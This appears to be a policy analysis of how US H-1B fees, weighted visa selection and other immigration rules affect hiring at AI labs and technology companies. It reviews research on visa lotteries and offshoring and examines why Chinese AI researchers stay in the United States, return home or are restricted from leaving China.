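Registrations for the annual draw fell 38%, from 343,981 for the 2026 allocation to 211,600 for 2027. The fee and the weighting both applied to the 2027 draw, so their effects can't be separated from the total alone. A rough calculation suggests that the fee could account for the whole fall. If the 48% of new H-1B holders without an American education had all been abroad, and employers had dropped 91% of them, registrations would have fallen by about 44%. Weighting may still have contributed. Justin Parsons, an immigration lawyer cited by Business Today (2026), said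 that some employers skipped the draw to see how the new rules would work, and an economist at the jobs site Indeed said that companies may be less willing to sponsor new graduates with poor odds of selection.

Figures for individual companies come from labor condition applications, the forms employers file before an H-1B petition. Business Insider compared the forms the Labor Department had certified with those from a year earlier.

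| Company | October–December 2025, change on the year | January–March 2026, change on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not reported | 10 to 59 |
| OpenAI | Not reported | 20 to 63 |
| Nvidia | 369 to 434 | 641 to 765 |
| Meta | Down by about half | Down 3% |
| Microsoft | Down | Down 20% |
| Amazon | 4,647 to 3,057 | Down 30% |
| Google | Down by about half | Down 64% |

The figures for late 2025 appear in EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires* and Particle.news' *Big Tech H-1B Filings Drop in Q1 FY2026*, and those for early 2026 in Business Today. Munis (2026) found the same split in a separate analysis for Fortune, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*. The filings can't confirm her headline's claim that AI companies are "paying up". As she notes, the filings include promotions and transfers, to which the fee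 mostly didn't apply. Companies also couldn't file for that year's lottery winners until after the March registration, so many of the filings from January to March were probably for people who already held an H-1B.

The number of forms is also a poor guide to the number of people hired, partly because one form can cover several jobs. The National Foundation for American Policy's *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) counts 2,873 certified forms at Google for new software developers alone in the first nine months of the 2025 fiscal year. Google had 1,050 approvals for new H-1B workers of any kind in the whole year. Amazon had about 4,700 forms for new employment in the same nine months and 4,644 approvals over the year. The same drop in forms could therefore mean a much smaller drop in hires at Google than at Amazon.

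Most of these jobs aren't in AI research. The Foundation classes more than 80% of the big technology companies' forms as connected to AI, but it counts software developers in general. Computer and information research scientists, the closest category to lab researchers, made up 16.5% of Meta's forms, 4.4% of Google's and 6.9% of Amazon's, so Amazon could cut its filings by a third without losing any AI researchers.

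Hiring plans explain at least some of the changes. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Department of Labour data shows Apple Meta, Google and Amazon have slashed*, and Google was also laying off staff. Meta's filings were down by half in one quarter and almost back to the previous year's level in the next, though the fee stayed the same. Nvidia's rise began before the fee existed. USCIS approved 291 new H-1B workers there in the 2023 fiscal year, 376 in 2024 and 563 in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were growing quickly, so their filings would probably have risen under the old rules too. Together they added only 92 forms.

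Across all employers, the drop in filings shrank over the year. The Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026) puts filings from October to June 8.8% below the year before. The Department's running totals imply falls of 23% in October–December, about 8% in January–March and about 3% in April–June. The fee was in force in all three quarters, so either employers adapted to it, perhaps by hiring people already in the country, or the October–December fall also had other causes. AILA's *OFLC Releases Public Disclosure Data and Selected Program Statistics* (2026) reports that on 14 August the Department published company-level files covering the period to the end of June. These files could show whether the split between AI labs and larger companies lasted into the months when employers file for workers selected in the H-1B lottery.

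### Whether the fee favours rich labs

When the $100,000 fee appeared, Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted in Fortune (2025) that it "won't bother big tech" but would cripple start-ups. Bloomberg Government's *Trump H-1B Fees Pose Threats to AI Startups’ Access to Talent* (2025) reported the same worry about start-ups among industry officials and lobbyists. Filings at Amazon and Google later fell, which doesn't fit Tan's prediction very well. Munis argues that paying $100,000 for every new worker could exceed the budget of a company that sponsors thousands, while the fee is trivial for a lab hiring a few hundred researchers.

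Amazon could afford the fee, though. Paying $103,265 for each of its 4,644 new H-1B workers in 2025 would cost about $480 million, while Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together expected to spend nearly $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. A better explanation is that companies weigh the fee against the value of each hire. Spread over six years, $103,265 adds about 11% to the salary of an engineer on $150,000, which might be enough to make a local candidate or an office in Toronto more attractive. For a researcher on $1 million, it adds less than 2%. By that reasoning, the fee favours the employers that hire the most highly paid people, above all frontier labs.

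For start-ups, the problem is risk. A company with $3 million in the bank would spend over 3% of it on one petition, and would get nothing back if USCIS refused the petition or the worker left after six months. A large company can spread such losses over hundreds of hires. DHS found that the $103,265 fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 small entities, 76% of those it examined. Britta Glennon, co-author of the study of doctoral graduates, told Osmonbekov that large companies can place people in Canada or India instead, while start-ups have fewer ways round the problem.

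*Trump's $100K H‑1B Fee Was Meant to Slow Foreign Tech Hiring* (Bodley, 2026) reports PitchBook's finding that some of the 30 most valuable American start-ups increased their H-1B hiring under the $100,000 fee, and that the gap between the best-funded start-ups and the rest widened. But an immigration lawyer quoted in the article said that none of her clients had paid the fee, and that they had instead hired people who already held H-1Bs at other companies or used other routes that didn't trigger it. If rich labs did the same, the fee gave them an advantage mainly because they could outbid other employers for foreign researchers already in the United States, and these hires did not increase the number of researchers in the country.

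The claim is probably right about the $103,265 fee, which would leave far fewer ways to avoid paying, but the filings don't establish it for the $100,000 fee. Weighted selection may already matter more to the labs. It costs them nothing extra, no court has blocked it, and on the figures above it gives their best-paid candidates about three times the odds of a new graduate applying through a start-up.

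### The administration's case

In the 2025 proclamation, the administration argued that employers abuse the H-1B to replace Americans and hold down wages, and that some of the abuse threatens national security. It said a high fee would discourage this while still letting companies bring in the "best of the best". It defends weighted selection similarly, as a way to favour skilled and well-paid workers without shutting anyone out. It justifies the $103,265 fee differently, saying that employers should cover costs that otherwise fall on taxpayers. Some AI company leaders welcomed the original fee. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that using financial incentives in skilled immigration "seems good" to him.

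The random draw was a poor way to choose because it gave a junior programmer at an outsourcing company the same chance as a researcher whom several labs wanted. The wage-ranking simulation supports the administration on that point. If filings held up at AI labs and fell elsewhere because of the fee, that is also roughly what the administration predicted.

The evidence on abuse is weaker. Critics of the H-1B have long focused on outsourcing companies, but those companies were already using it less before any of these rules. The National Foundation for American Policy found that the seven largest Indian-based companies received 4,573 approvals for new H-1B workers in the 2025 fiscal year, 70% fewer than ten years earlier. A fall in H-1B filings also doesn't mean that companies hired Americans instead, since Amazon and Google were cutting jobs at the time. Glennon says that multinationals that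 can't get H-1Bs tend to hire at their foreign offices. Under an executive order, agencies must now consider recent layoffs when they review some H-1B applications. That addresses the complaint about replacing Americans more directly than a flat fee does, but the order has not yet changed the standards for deciding petitions.

A flat fee applies equally to researchers who might pass secrets to a foreign government and those who wouldn't. Kraus suggests that better vetting and cybersecurity at the labs would address this security risk with fewer drawbacks. He also thinks the effects on AI were incidental, since White House AI adviser David Sacks had said that nobody on the AI team would work on immigration policy.

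There is a trade-off between protecting some American workers from competition and having the strongest possible AI industry. But selecting people by fee and salary also harms the industry, because it favours those who have already proved their worth. Glennon expects the $103,265 fee to remove entry-level workers from the programme almost entirely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised Trump's moves on immigration when the $100,000 fee came in, but later told CNBC that his own family could not have afforded it.

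## What happens to firms and research when borders open or close

Visa rules change which employers sponsor foreign workers, but how much research a company or country loses as a result is harder to measure. Companies that hire H-1B workers grow faster and patent more than companies that don't, but this may be because successful companies hire more people of every kind. Economists have therefore looked for cases where chance or politics decided who could come.

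### Why a visa lottery works as an experiment

Because the visa draw is random, a later gap between winning and losing companies is probably the effect of the visa. But a company that applies for more visas will win more, so Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, subtract the number each company could expect to win from the number it won. They compare companies by the difference, their "chance wins". A company that enters four applications at even odds can expect two visas, so if it gets three, it has one chance win.

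The method works best for small employers. In April 2007, there were 123,480 applications for 65,000 visas, so each had about a 53% chance. A company with one application got either a visa or nothing, while a company with 1,000 would nearly always have won between 495 and 558, so luck hardly changed its workforce.

Missing records are another difficulty, because USCIS returned the losing applications of 2007 without recording them. Researchers therefore have to estimate each company's lottery entries from its labor condition applications, which overstate the number. Mahajan, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers*, began with 182,951 likely entries, about 50% more than USCIS had received. They then dropped companies whose number of labor condition applications was implausible given how many visas they had won, and repeated the analysis on the 2020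 lottery, for which full records exist.

### What the lottery studies found

Doran et al. and Mahajan et al. reach nearly opposite conclusions about jobs. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, 2021) looks only at start-ups and finds large benefits.

| | Doran and colleagues | Dimmock and colleagues | Mahajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | Small draws in 2005 and 2006, for applications filed on the day the cap filled | Full draws for fiscal years 2008, 2009, 2014 and 2015 | Full draw in 2007; 2020 as a check |
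| Companies | 2,750 of all kinds | Start-ups, mostly in high technology | About 20,000 of all kinds |
| Jobs | Each extra visa displaces about 1.5 other workers | Not a main outcome | Each extra visa raises total staff by 0.83 |
| Patents | No measurable change | Up 5.8% for a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of applications won | Not measured |
| Business results | Some evidence of higher profits | Chance of new outside funding within three years up 4.4 points, for the same rise | Survival up 2.5 points and revenue up more than 20% for winning every application instead of none |

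Doran and colleagues matched visa lottery results to tax records and patents. They estimated that an extra visa brought in one worker and displaced about one and a half, so total staff fell by about half a person, though they can't rule out one-for-one displacement. For companies with up to ten employees, they estimated the effect of a visa on patents at 0.03%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42% to +0.47%. They also tried four other methods, including comparing companies that applied just before the cap filled with those that applied on the day it filled. Every method showed displacement, between 0.7 and 1.5 workers per visa, and none showed a meaningful rise in patents.

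The jobs may explain why patents didn't rise. Most H-1B applications were for "systems analysis and programming", and Doran and colleagues found that the pay was closest to that of computer support staff and systems administrators. Software engineers in the same states earned considerably more.

Dimmock and colleagues report their results per standard deviation of the win rate, which makes the effects look smaller than they are. A win rate runs from 0 to 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. If the effect is proportional, going from losing every application to winning them all raises the chance of new funding by at least nine percentage points, from a base of about 44%. Start-ups with higher win rates were also more likely to be acquired or go public. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2020) summarised an earlier draft covering 1,900 start-ups, in which winners were 3.5 percentage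 points more likely to go public within five years.

The funding gains were concentrated among start-ups that offered their foreign candidates more than the government's benchmark wage for the job. That is hard to explain if the visas only supplied cheap labour. But Doran and colleagues found that payroll per employee fell at smaller companies that won visas, which fits the cheap-labour account better.

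Mahajan and colleagues identified the extra workers using census records of each employee's country of birth and likely education. Of the 0.83 workers added per visa, 0.29 were immigrants with degrees, 0.10 were American-born graduates and 0.44 had no degree. The total is imprecise, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The economists counted closed companies as having no revenue, so part of the 20% revenue effect reflects whether companies survived.

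If losing companies had gone without, each visa would have added one graduate immigrant rather than 0.29. Mahajan and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these companies hired other immigrants instead. Some seem to have hired Canadians and Mexicans, who can use a separate visa under the North American trade agreement.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about jobs arises because economists studied different draws. When Doran and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis on the 2007 draw, they found that an extra visa raised total staff by 0.36. Using the 2007 draw instead of the earlier ones therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between −0.5 and +0.83. The rest of the gap comes from differences in method and is small enough to be chance.

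In 2005 and 2006 the H-1B cap took weeks or months to fill, and only applications that arrived on the last day went into a lottery. Mahajan and colleagues found that about 60% of the companies in the two main draws had already won approval for at least one H-1B worker that year. In the 2005 draw, the average was 18.8 approvals and the median was two. A visa won in these lotteries usually added to approvals the company already had. In 2007 the lottery covered every ordinary application, so a company that lost could be left with no H-1B worker.

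Dimmock and colleagues argue that a company which badly needed someone would not have waited until the last day to apply. Doran and colleagues have evidence that last-day applicants were not second-rate companies: they were more likely than earlier applicants to have patented before, and they sought workers with higher degrees and salaries. Both points can be right, because an innovative company that has already hired many foreign programmers in a year may gain little from one more.

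The earlier draws were also lopsided. About 4% of applications won in the main 2005 draw and 98% in the main 2006 draw, so there were few winners to study in one and few losers in the other. That limits what the draws can show about research-intensive companies. When Doran and colleagues looked only at companies that had patented before, the lottery sample was too small, so they had to rely on their other methods. These still showed no rise in patents, which challenges the expectation that more visas mean more invention at every kind of technology company.

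The effect of a visa also depends on company size. Mahajan and colleagues found that a visa added about one worker at companies with up to ten staff, 0.2 at those with 10 to 100, and no detectable number at larger ones. The result for large companies is weak evidence because their success rates in the visa lottery hardly vary, but a small effect is plausible, since large companies have more ways to replace a lost candidate.

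The studies suggest that a first skilled foreign hire can make a large difference to a small company that needs a particular skill. They offer much weaker evidence that one more visa increases research at a company that already has many.

Studies of visa lotteries miss the foreign researchers who decide not to join a start-up, because a company enters the lottery only after someone has agreed to come. Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups* reports on a survey by Michael Roach and John Skrentny of 2,324 people who earned science and engineering doctorates at US universities and went into industrial research. Only 6.8% of the foreign graduates joined a start-up, compared with 15.8% of the Americans, although the foreign graduates had shown more interest in start-ups as students and were as likely to receive offers. Roach and Skrentny suspect that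 worries about visas put them off. If so, the lottery studies underestimate how much visa rules harm start-ups.

### Displacement and growth

Whether an immigrant displaces a native worker depends on how easily a company can swap one for the other and how much it can expand when its costs fall or its products improve. In their model, Mahajan and colleagues measure the first with an elasticity of substitution and the second with an elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in sales when the price drops by 1%. In the simplest version, with only graduate workers, an additional immigrant leads the company to hire more natives if the demand elasticity is larger, and fewer if the substitution elasticity is larger.

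They take an elasticity of demand of 2.92 from earlier research and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 4.3. Because the second figure is larger, their model implies some displacement among the most similar workers. In the data, a 10% increase in young, recently hired immigrant graduates was associated with a fall of about 2% in American-born graduates of the same kind, though a fall that small could be due to chance. They expect immigrant and American-born workers to be even more interchangeable among computer scientists alone.

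Other employees mostly gained. Young graduates who had recently joined a winning company earned 4–5% more than those at losing companies, wherever they were born. Young American-born graduates who had been there longer earned 5% less and were more likely to leave.

These effects within companies can't show what the country would gain from issuing more visas, because under a fixed cap each winner takes a place that somebody else could have had. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024) addresses this question with a model of the whole economy. In the model, removing the main obstacles to hiring skilled immigrants raises average productivity, mostly because more young companies start and survive while older, less productive ones close. That fits the lottery evidence on survival, but the size of any national gain depends on the model's assumptions.

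### Jobs that move abroad

Large companies can also employ the person they wanted in another country. After the US government cut the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, multinationals that depended on H-1B workers increased their foreign staff by 27% more than others did, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). The figure comes from Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), which linked visa records to data on the foreign operations of US multinationals. Glennon estimates that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa refusal, and the most international companies hired 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada, and research-intensive work moved most.

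For a company with offices in many countries, a visa limit mostly changes where people work. The United States loses the researcher and what nearby colleagues would have learned from them, but the company keeps most of the work, and the world may lose little.

Frontier labs could easily respond in the same way because they already have offices abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic both had offices in London and Zurich before the $100,000 fee appeared in September 2025, so the fee can't be why they opened them. Whatever the visa rules, a lab may open an office in Zurich because good researchers already live there and don't want to move. Showing that frontier labs behave like the companies Glennon studied would require comparing their visa refusals with their later hiring abroad, but labs don't publish their research staff by office.

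Moving research abroad should be easier for an AI lab than for, say, a drug company, because a researcher in Zurich can run experiments on chips in Texas. But the lab loses more by moving research abroad when the work depends on tacit knowledge, which is harder to pass on at a distance.

### Historical shocks

A visa lottery changes a company's staff by one or two people. Some historical events changed whole fields, which is closer to what a broad immigration rule would do.

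In the 1920s the United States introduced quotas that sharply reduced immigration from eastern and southern Europe. *Immigration, Science, and Invention* (Moser and San, 2020) compares the fields in which scientists from those regions had been active with other fields. After the quotas, American-born scientists patented less in the affected fields. They should have patented more if immigrants had mainly been taking opportunities from them.

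From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of the chemists moved to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared American patents in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose in the émigrés' fields, largely because new American inventors entered them. Because Germany lost the same people, the American gain doesn't measure what the world gained.

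Soviet mathematicians worked for decades with little Western contact and were especially strong in certain subjects. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of them moved to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians in those subjects then published less and often moved to lower-ranked universities. The newcomers were productive, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that they greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

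A plausible reason for the difference is how much room each field had to grow. Universities didn't create enough new mathematics posts for everyone, so newcomers took positions that would otherwise have gone to Americans. Chemists could start new lines of industrial research, which employed more people.

### Whether moving makes a researcher more productive

The world gains from migration if people do more research after they move, but it's hard to tell whether they do, because those who move are often the most able or ambitious.

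*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) accounts for differences in ability by studying medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Olympiad results measure talent before anyone has emigrated. Medallists who moved to the United States produced more research than equally successful medallists who settled elsewhere. The cost of studying abroad was a major obstacle, particularly for people from poorer countries.

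This is some of the best evidence that barriers to migration reduce research worldwide as well as in the United States. It isn't conclusive, because two teenagers with the same score may differ in how much they want to do research, and the keener one may be more likely to leave.

In *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science*, Yan, Ni and colleagues (2026) linked 236,394 faculty members at US universities to their publications between 2011 and 2020. Those with a final degree from abroad made up about 11% of the faculty but produced 14–16% of the most-cited 1% of papers. Much of that advantage disappears among faculty at the same university, in the same broad field, at the same rank and in the same year.

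Perhaps strong universities make people more productive, and foreign-trained professors are more likely to work at them. Or perhaps these universities hire people who would have done well anyway. The comparison also leaves out researchers who stayed abroad, so it can't show what a professor from Zurich or Beijing would have achieved at home.

### The estimate for fewer foreign graduates

*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026), published by IZA, a network of labour economists, is the most direct attempt to calculate the cost of the recent US changes. It estimates what would happen if the number of foreign science and engineering graduates entering the US workforce each year fell by a third and stayed there. The skilled technical workforce would end up 6.2% smaller, and the part of it with doctorates 11.4% smaller. After a decade, the lost output would be $240–481 billion a year.

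The evidence for the calculation's three steps is uneven. The first step is the fall of one third, which Clemens and colleagues base partly on surveys that asked current and prospective foreign students how they would respond to the proposed restrictions. Survey answers are open to the usual doubts, and the restrictions have also changed. Clemens and colleagues assumed that the government would end OPT and limit student stays to four years, but by late 2026 the OPT proposal was a fee instead, and a court had blocked the limit.

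Their second justification is that abolishing OPT would by itself cause a loss of about that size, even if just as many students enrolled. In their data on visa changes, about 33% of foreign technical graduates moved to an H-1B after OPT, while only 14% went straight from a student visa. OPT therefore accounted for about 70% of those who got an H-1B by either route. Unless most of the graduates who used OPT found another way to stay, losing a third of the inflow looks like a cautious estimate for outright abolition. The estimate is much less certain for a fee that some employers would pay.

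In the second step, Clemens and colleagues estimate how much a fall in foreign graduates would shrink the workforce, using government records on how many graduates stay and how they change status. They conclude that American graduates or people trained abroad are unlikely to fill the gap. Their figures allow for the many foreign graduates who go home anyway. In the records, 78% of foreign graduates with technical degrees went straight into the US workforce.

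The dollar figure depends most on the last step, which links workers to economic growth. Drawing on earlier research about innovation, Clemens and colleagues assume that the smaller workforce would lower productivity growth by 0.08 to 0.16 percentage points a year. Over ten years that adds up to 0.8–1.6% of output, or roughly $240–480 billion in an economy of about $30 trillion. Doubling the assumed effect on growth doubles the cost, so the range mostly reflects uncertainty about that effect.

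The lottery studies can't confirm this estimate. Dimmock and colleagues' results on start-ups support the idea that skilled immigrants raise innovation, but Doran and colleagues found no such effect at ordinary H-1B employers. The estimate also covers only the United States. The world would probably lose less, because graduates who don't stay there would work elsewhere. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, commissioned the paper but did not endorse its conclusions. Two of its three authors work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank active in the debate over skilled immigration.

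### How far this carries over to AI labs

None of these studies covers a frontier lab, and most concern people whose work needed little expensive equipment, whereas AI researchers also need computing power.

The lab described earlier has ten researchers and enough chips to keep eight busy. Hiring an eleventh adds nothing if she is only as good as the others, because she can run experiments only when somebody else doesn't. If she learns 1.5 times as much as her colleagues from the same compute, giving her one of the eight shares raises the lab's output from 8 to 8.5, or about 6%. Her own output is 1.5, but the lab gains only 0.5 because a colleague would have produced 1 with that share.

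In the short run, a frontier lab resembles American mathematics in the 1990s, except that researchers compete for compute instead of university posts. A newcomer can displace an incumbent's experiments without anyone losing a job. Over several years, the lab may look more like chemistry in the 1930s, since it can buy more chips, and investors may pay for them because it has attracted good people. Which comparison is closer depends on how quickly compute grows relative to the number of researchers who can use it well.

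Dimmock and colleagues' findings apply best to AI start-ups. Young AI companies resemble the firms in the study's sample, and the outside funding that follows a visa win can pay for compute as well as staff. But if investors have a fixed amount to spend on AI, some of that money would otherwise have gone to a rival, so the field as a whole would gain less than the winning company.

The 2007 lottery offers mixed evidence about established labs. Labs pay very well, and Mahajan and colleagues found the strongest effects at high-wage companies. Winning every application raised employment by about 6% at a company with average wages and by about 17% at one whose wages were a standard deviation higher. High-wage companies also hired more American-born graduates after winning. But frontier labs have far more than 100 employees, and companies with more than 100 seemed able to replace the people they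 lost. Losing a single lottery draw therefore probably does a frontier lab little harm unless the candidate has a rare skill.

Doran and colleagues' results are least informative about people who choose research directions, because the typical worker in their data earned about as much as support staff. The results may be a better guide to the larger group of engineers who maintain a lab's software. They also apply to a lab that already has several foreign specialists in the same area, where hiring another may mostly mean not hiring a similar candidate.

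Companies that lost the 2007 lottery could still hire foreign graduates on OPT or recruit from other employers. A broad restriction may close off both options at once. If fewer foreign students came, both groups would shrink, and every lab would be looking for replacements among the same people. The lottery results would then understate the damage, and the 1920s quotas would be a better guide, although access to chips did not limit scientists then.

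The IZA estimate is little help in predicting how such a loss would be divided among employers. A one-third fall in foreign graduates needn't reduce hiring at frontier labs by a third, because the labs can outbid universities and smaller companies for the graduates who remain. Those other employers would probably run short first, including the university departments that train the labs' future researchers.

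## Why researchers return home, stay there or choose another country

Visa rules are only one of the things that affect whether foreign researchers choose to work in the United States. Most of the evidence concerns people from China, the largest foreign group in American AI research.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang identified the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in a sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors, then looked up where they worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. US institutions therefore lost about 2.3% of the group a year. Because the sample is small, the share of all such researchers who moved to China could be from about 5% to 18%, but even 18% would be far from a mass return.

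It also fits the older pattern, in which nine out of ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States up to 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET, the Georgetown University centre. Many of the 87 researchers changed jobs, mostly leaving universities for companies. By 2025, 41 worked for US companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

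Even if few researchers return, they can matter if they are unusually productive. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities, where they will train other researchers. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and adapt.

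The American loss is smaller than Moonshot's whole output, though. If Yang had stayed, he might have joined a lab that already had people with similar skills, and Chinese investors would probably have backed somebody else. China therefore gained the difference between Moonshot and whatever those investors would have funded instead. Americans also get some of the benefit, because many US start-ups now build on Kimi and other open Chinese models, according to Sheehan and Zhuang.

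### Whether new students still come

The follow-up covered only researchers who were already in the United States in 2019, so it can't show whether younger researchers still want to go there. Other figures suggest that fewer do. In the 2019 sample, 56% of Chinese-origin authors were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. If a tenth of those in the United States had returned to China and nobody else had moved, China's share would have risen to about 43%. In the 2025 sample it was 69%. The samples differ, but returns by people from the 2019 group can explain only a small part of that rise. Most of the rest probably comes from newer researchers who stayed in China, though some will have studied abroad after 2019 and returned.

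Two surveys cited by Mint seem to disagree about whether Chinese doctoral students abroad want to return home. In a federal census, four out of five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who earned US research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay in the country. In a LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students abroad, 59% planned to return in 2025, up from 38% in 2024. LinkedIn's respondents were not all in the United States, and the survey may have attracted students who were already looking for work in China. The federal figure is the better measure of how many wanted to stay, but it is older and could have missed a recent change in students' plans.

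Neither survey includes students who never left China. A computer science professor at a leading public university in the United States told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. This is one person's experience, but a follow-up of established researchers would not show such a change for years.

### Who works at DeepSeek

A Chinese lab can also recruit people who never left China. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the careers of people named on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 people with career records there, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been at a US institution at some point, most for only one year.

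The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update added two papers and found nearly the same home-trained share (145 of 271 authors, or 53.5%). The 31 people who appear on all seven papers look more international, as only ten of them have purely Chinese careers. Across the whole group, the share with US experience rose to about 30%, although the update used a stricter test for including authors. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a company can find most of its staff at home, but weaker evidence that it could have succeeded without people who had trained or worked abroad.

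The Hoover researchers also conclude that American institutions train people who then leave. They base this on their finding that 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This finding is weak evidence of how well the United States keeps researchers, because people named on DeepSeek papers are likely to be in China, and the sample leaves out everyone who trained in the United States and then joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States, so their study is a much better guide to how many leave.

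The career records have errors too. OpenAlex places some DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, probably because it confuses them with people who have the same names. Mistakes like these make home-trained researchers look as if they had worked abroad. But somebody who took a degree abroad without publishing there would look home-trained, so the true share of home-trained researchers could be higher or lower. Some authors also don't do research. Of the 197 people on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 30 labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance.

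Shared names also cause confusion in the news. Two well-known AI researchers are called Yao Shunyu. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that one left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. The other left Anthropic for Google, so only the first moved from an American company to a Chinese one.

### Pay, senior posts and computing power

Chinese companies recruit hard in the United States. When Meta announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 10% of its staff, Allen Sun, a headhunter from Beijing, booked a trip to California. He told Mint that some of his clients would match or beat Silicon Valley salaries. ByteDance, Ant Group and the video company Kuaishou all had stands at NeurIPS 2025, where they looked for graduates who might return to China.

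It isn't clear how many people get such offers. According to Infocom, Damien Ma of Carnegie China says pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, but Mint reports that American companies still generally pay much more. Both may be right if Chinese companies match American pay only for the people they want most.

Some people are drawn by a more senior job or a change of career. Wu Yonghui was a vice president of research at Google, where he helped develop the Gemini models, and now leads research for ByteDance's AI arm. Jeff Li, a software engineer at Microsoft, wanted to try product management but felt that American companies mainly hired Chinese staff as engineers. He went back to Beijing in 2021 and now builds AI products for a start-up. He told Mint that his friends in the United States have green cards and houses but less freedom to change careers.

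Kelvin Sun, co-founder of DINQ, a company that tracks AI talent, says top researchers' main concerns are pay, computing power and research freedom. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, he says money gets people to join, but compute and the chance to have an impact make them stay. The United States is well ahead on compute, so American limits on selling advanced chips to China may also help American labs keep their researchers. But a Princeton student who was considering ByteDance told KrASIA that frontier work was possible in China too, which Sheehan says wasn't true five or ten years ago.

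### Visas and suspicion

Sheehan and Zhuang trace many of the pressures to leave to 2018, when the US government began to restrict visas for some Chinese students and discussed banning them altogether. Long delays in visa renewals left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors also charged Chinese researchers in high-profile cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

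Some researchers hesitate to travel because they fear they won't be able to get back in. Li told Mint that he was nervous about leaving the United States while he held an H-1B visa. Academics without visa problems are cautious too. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

Officials defend some of these measures as protection against espionage. Sheehan accepts that nobody can know how many researchers pass on secrets. But he estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine that thefts could match that contribution. His argument is strongest against broad restrictions. Careful checks on people with access to a lab's most valuable secrets may still be justified, since a single theft could be very damaging.

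None of this evidence separates the effect of harsher American policy from the appeal of improving Chinese AI companies, because both changes happened in the same years. The 87 people who stayed did so despite the pressure, which suggests that it has had a limited effect on researchers with settled careers, though students have less to give up. Some people also move for reasons that neither government controls, such as wanting to be near ageing parents.

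### Leaving China

Researchers in China who want to work abroad may also have trouble leaving. There are two kinds of restriction, only one of which appears in a published law.

The law, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other national departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. It limits bans for travel-document fraud and for crimes abroad to three years but sets no limit for technology cases. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can skip this if it might affect national security or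 a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan, lawyers who advise companies on the regulation, point out that officials can use it to ban people from leaving only if there has been an actual violation, not just because of their job or employer. The regulation also creates no general duty to ask permission before travelling. It is less clear what counts as a violation. Song and Guan tell companies to consider whether a conversation or remote access could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to check the export rules before an employee joins a competitor overseas. Much of an AI researcher's value to a foreign lab is tacit knowledge, so taking the job could itself raise the question of whether technology is being transferred.

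According to National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, the Chinese government had issued no detailed rules on how officials should apply this power. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), says outsiders will learn how widely China applies it only from actual cases. Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) reports that China's immigration authority told a state newspaper the regulation would not restrict normal travel.

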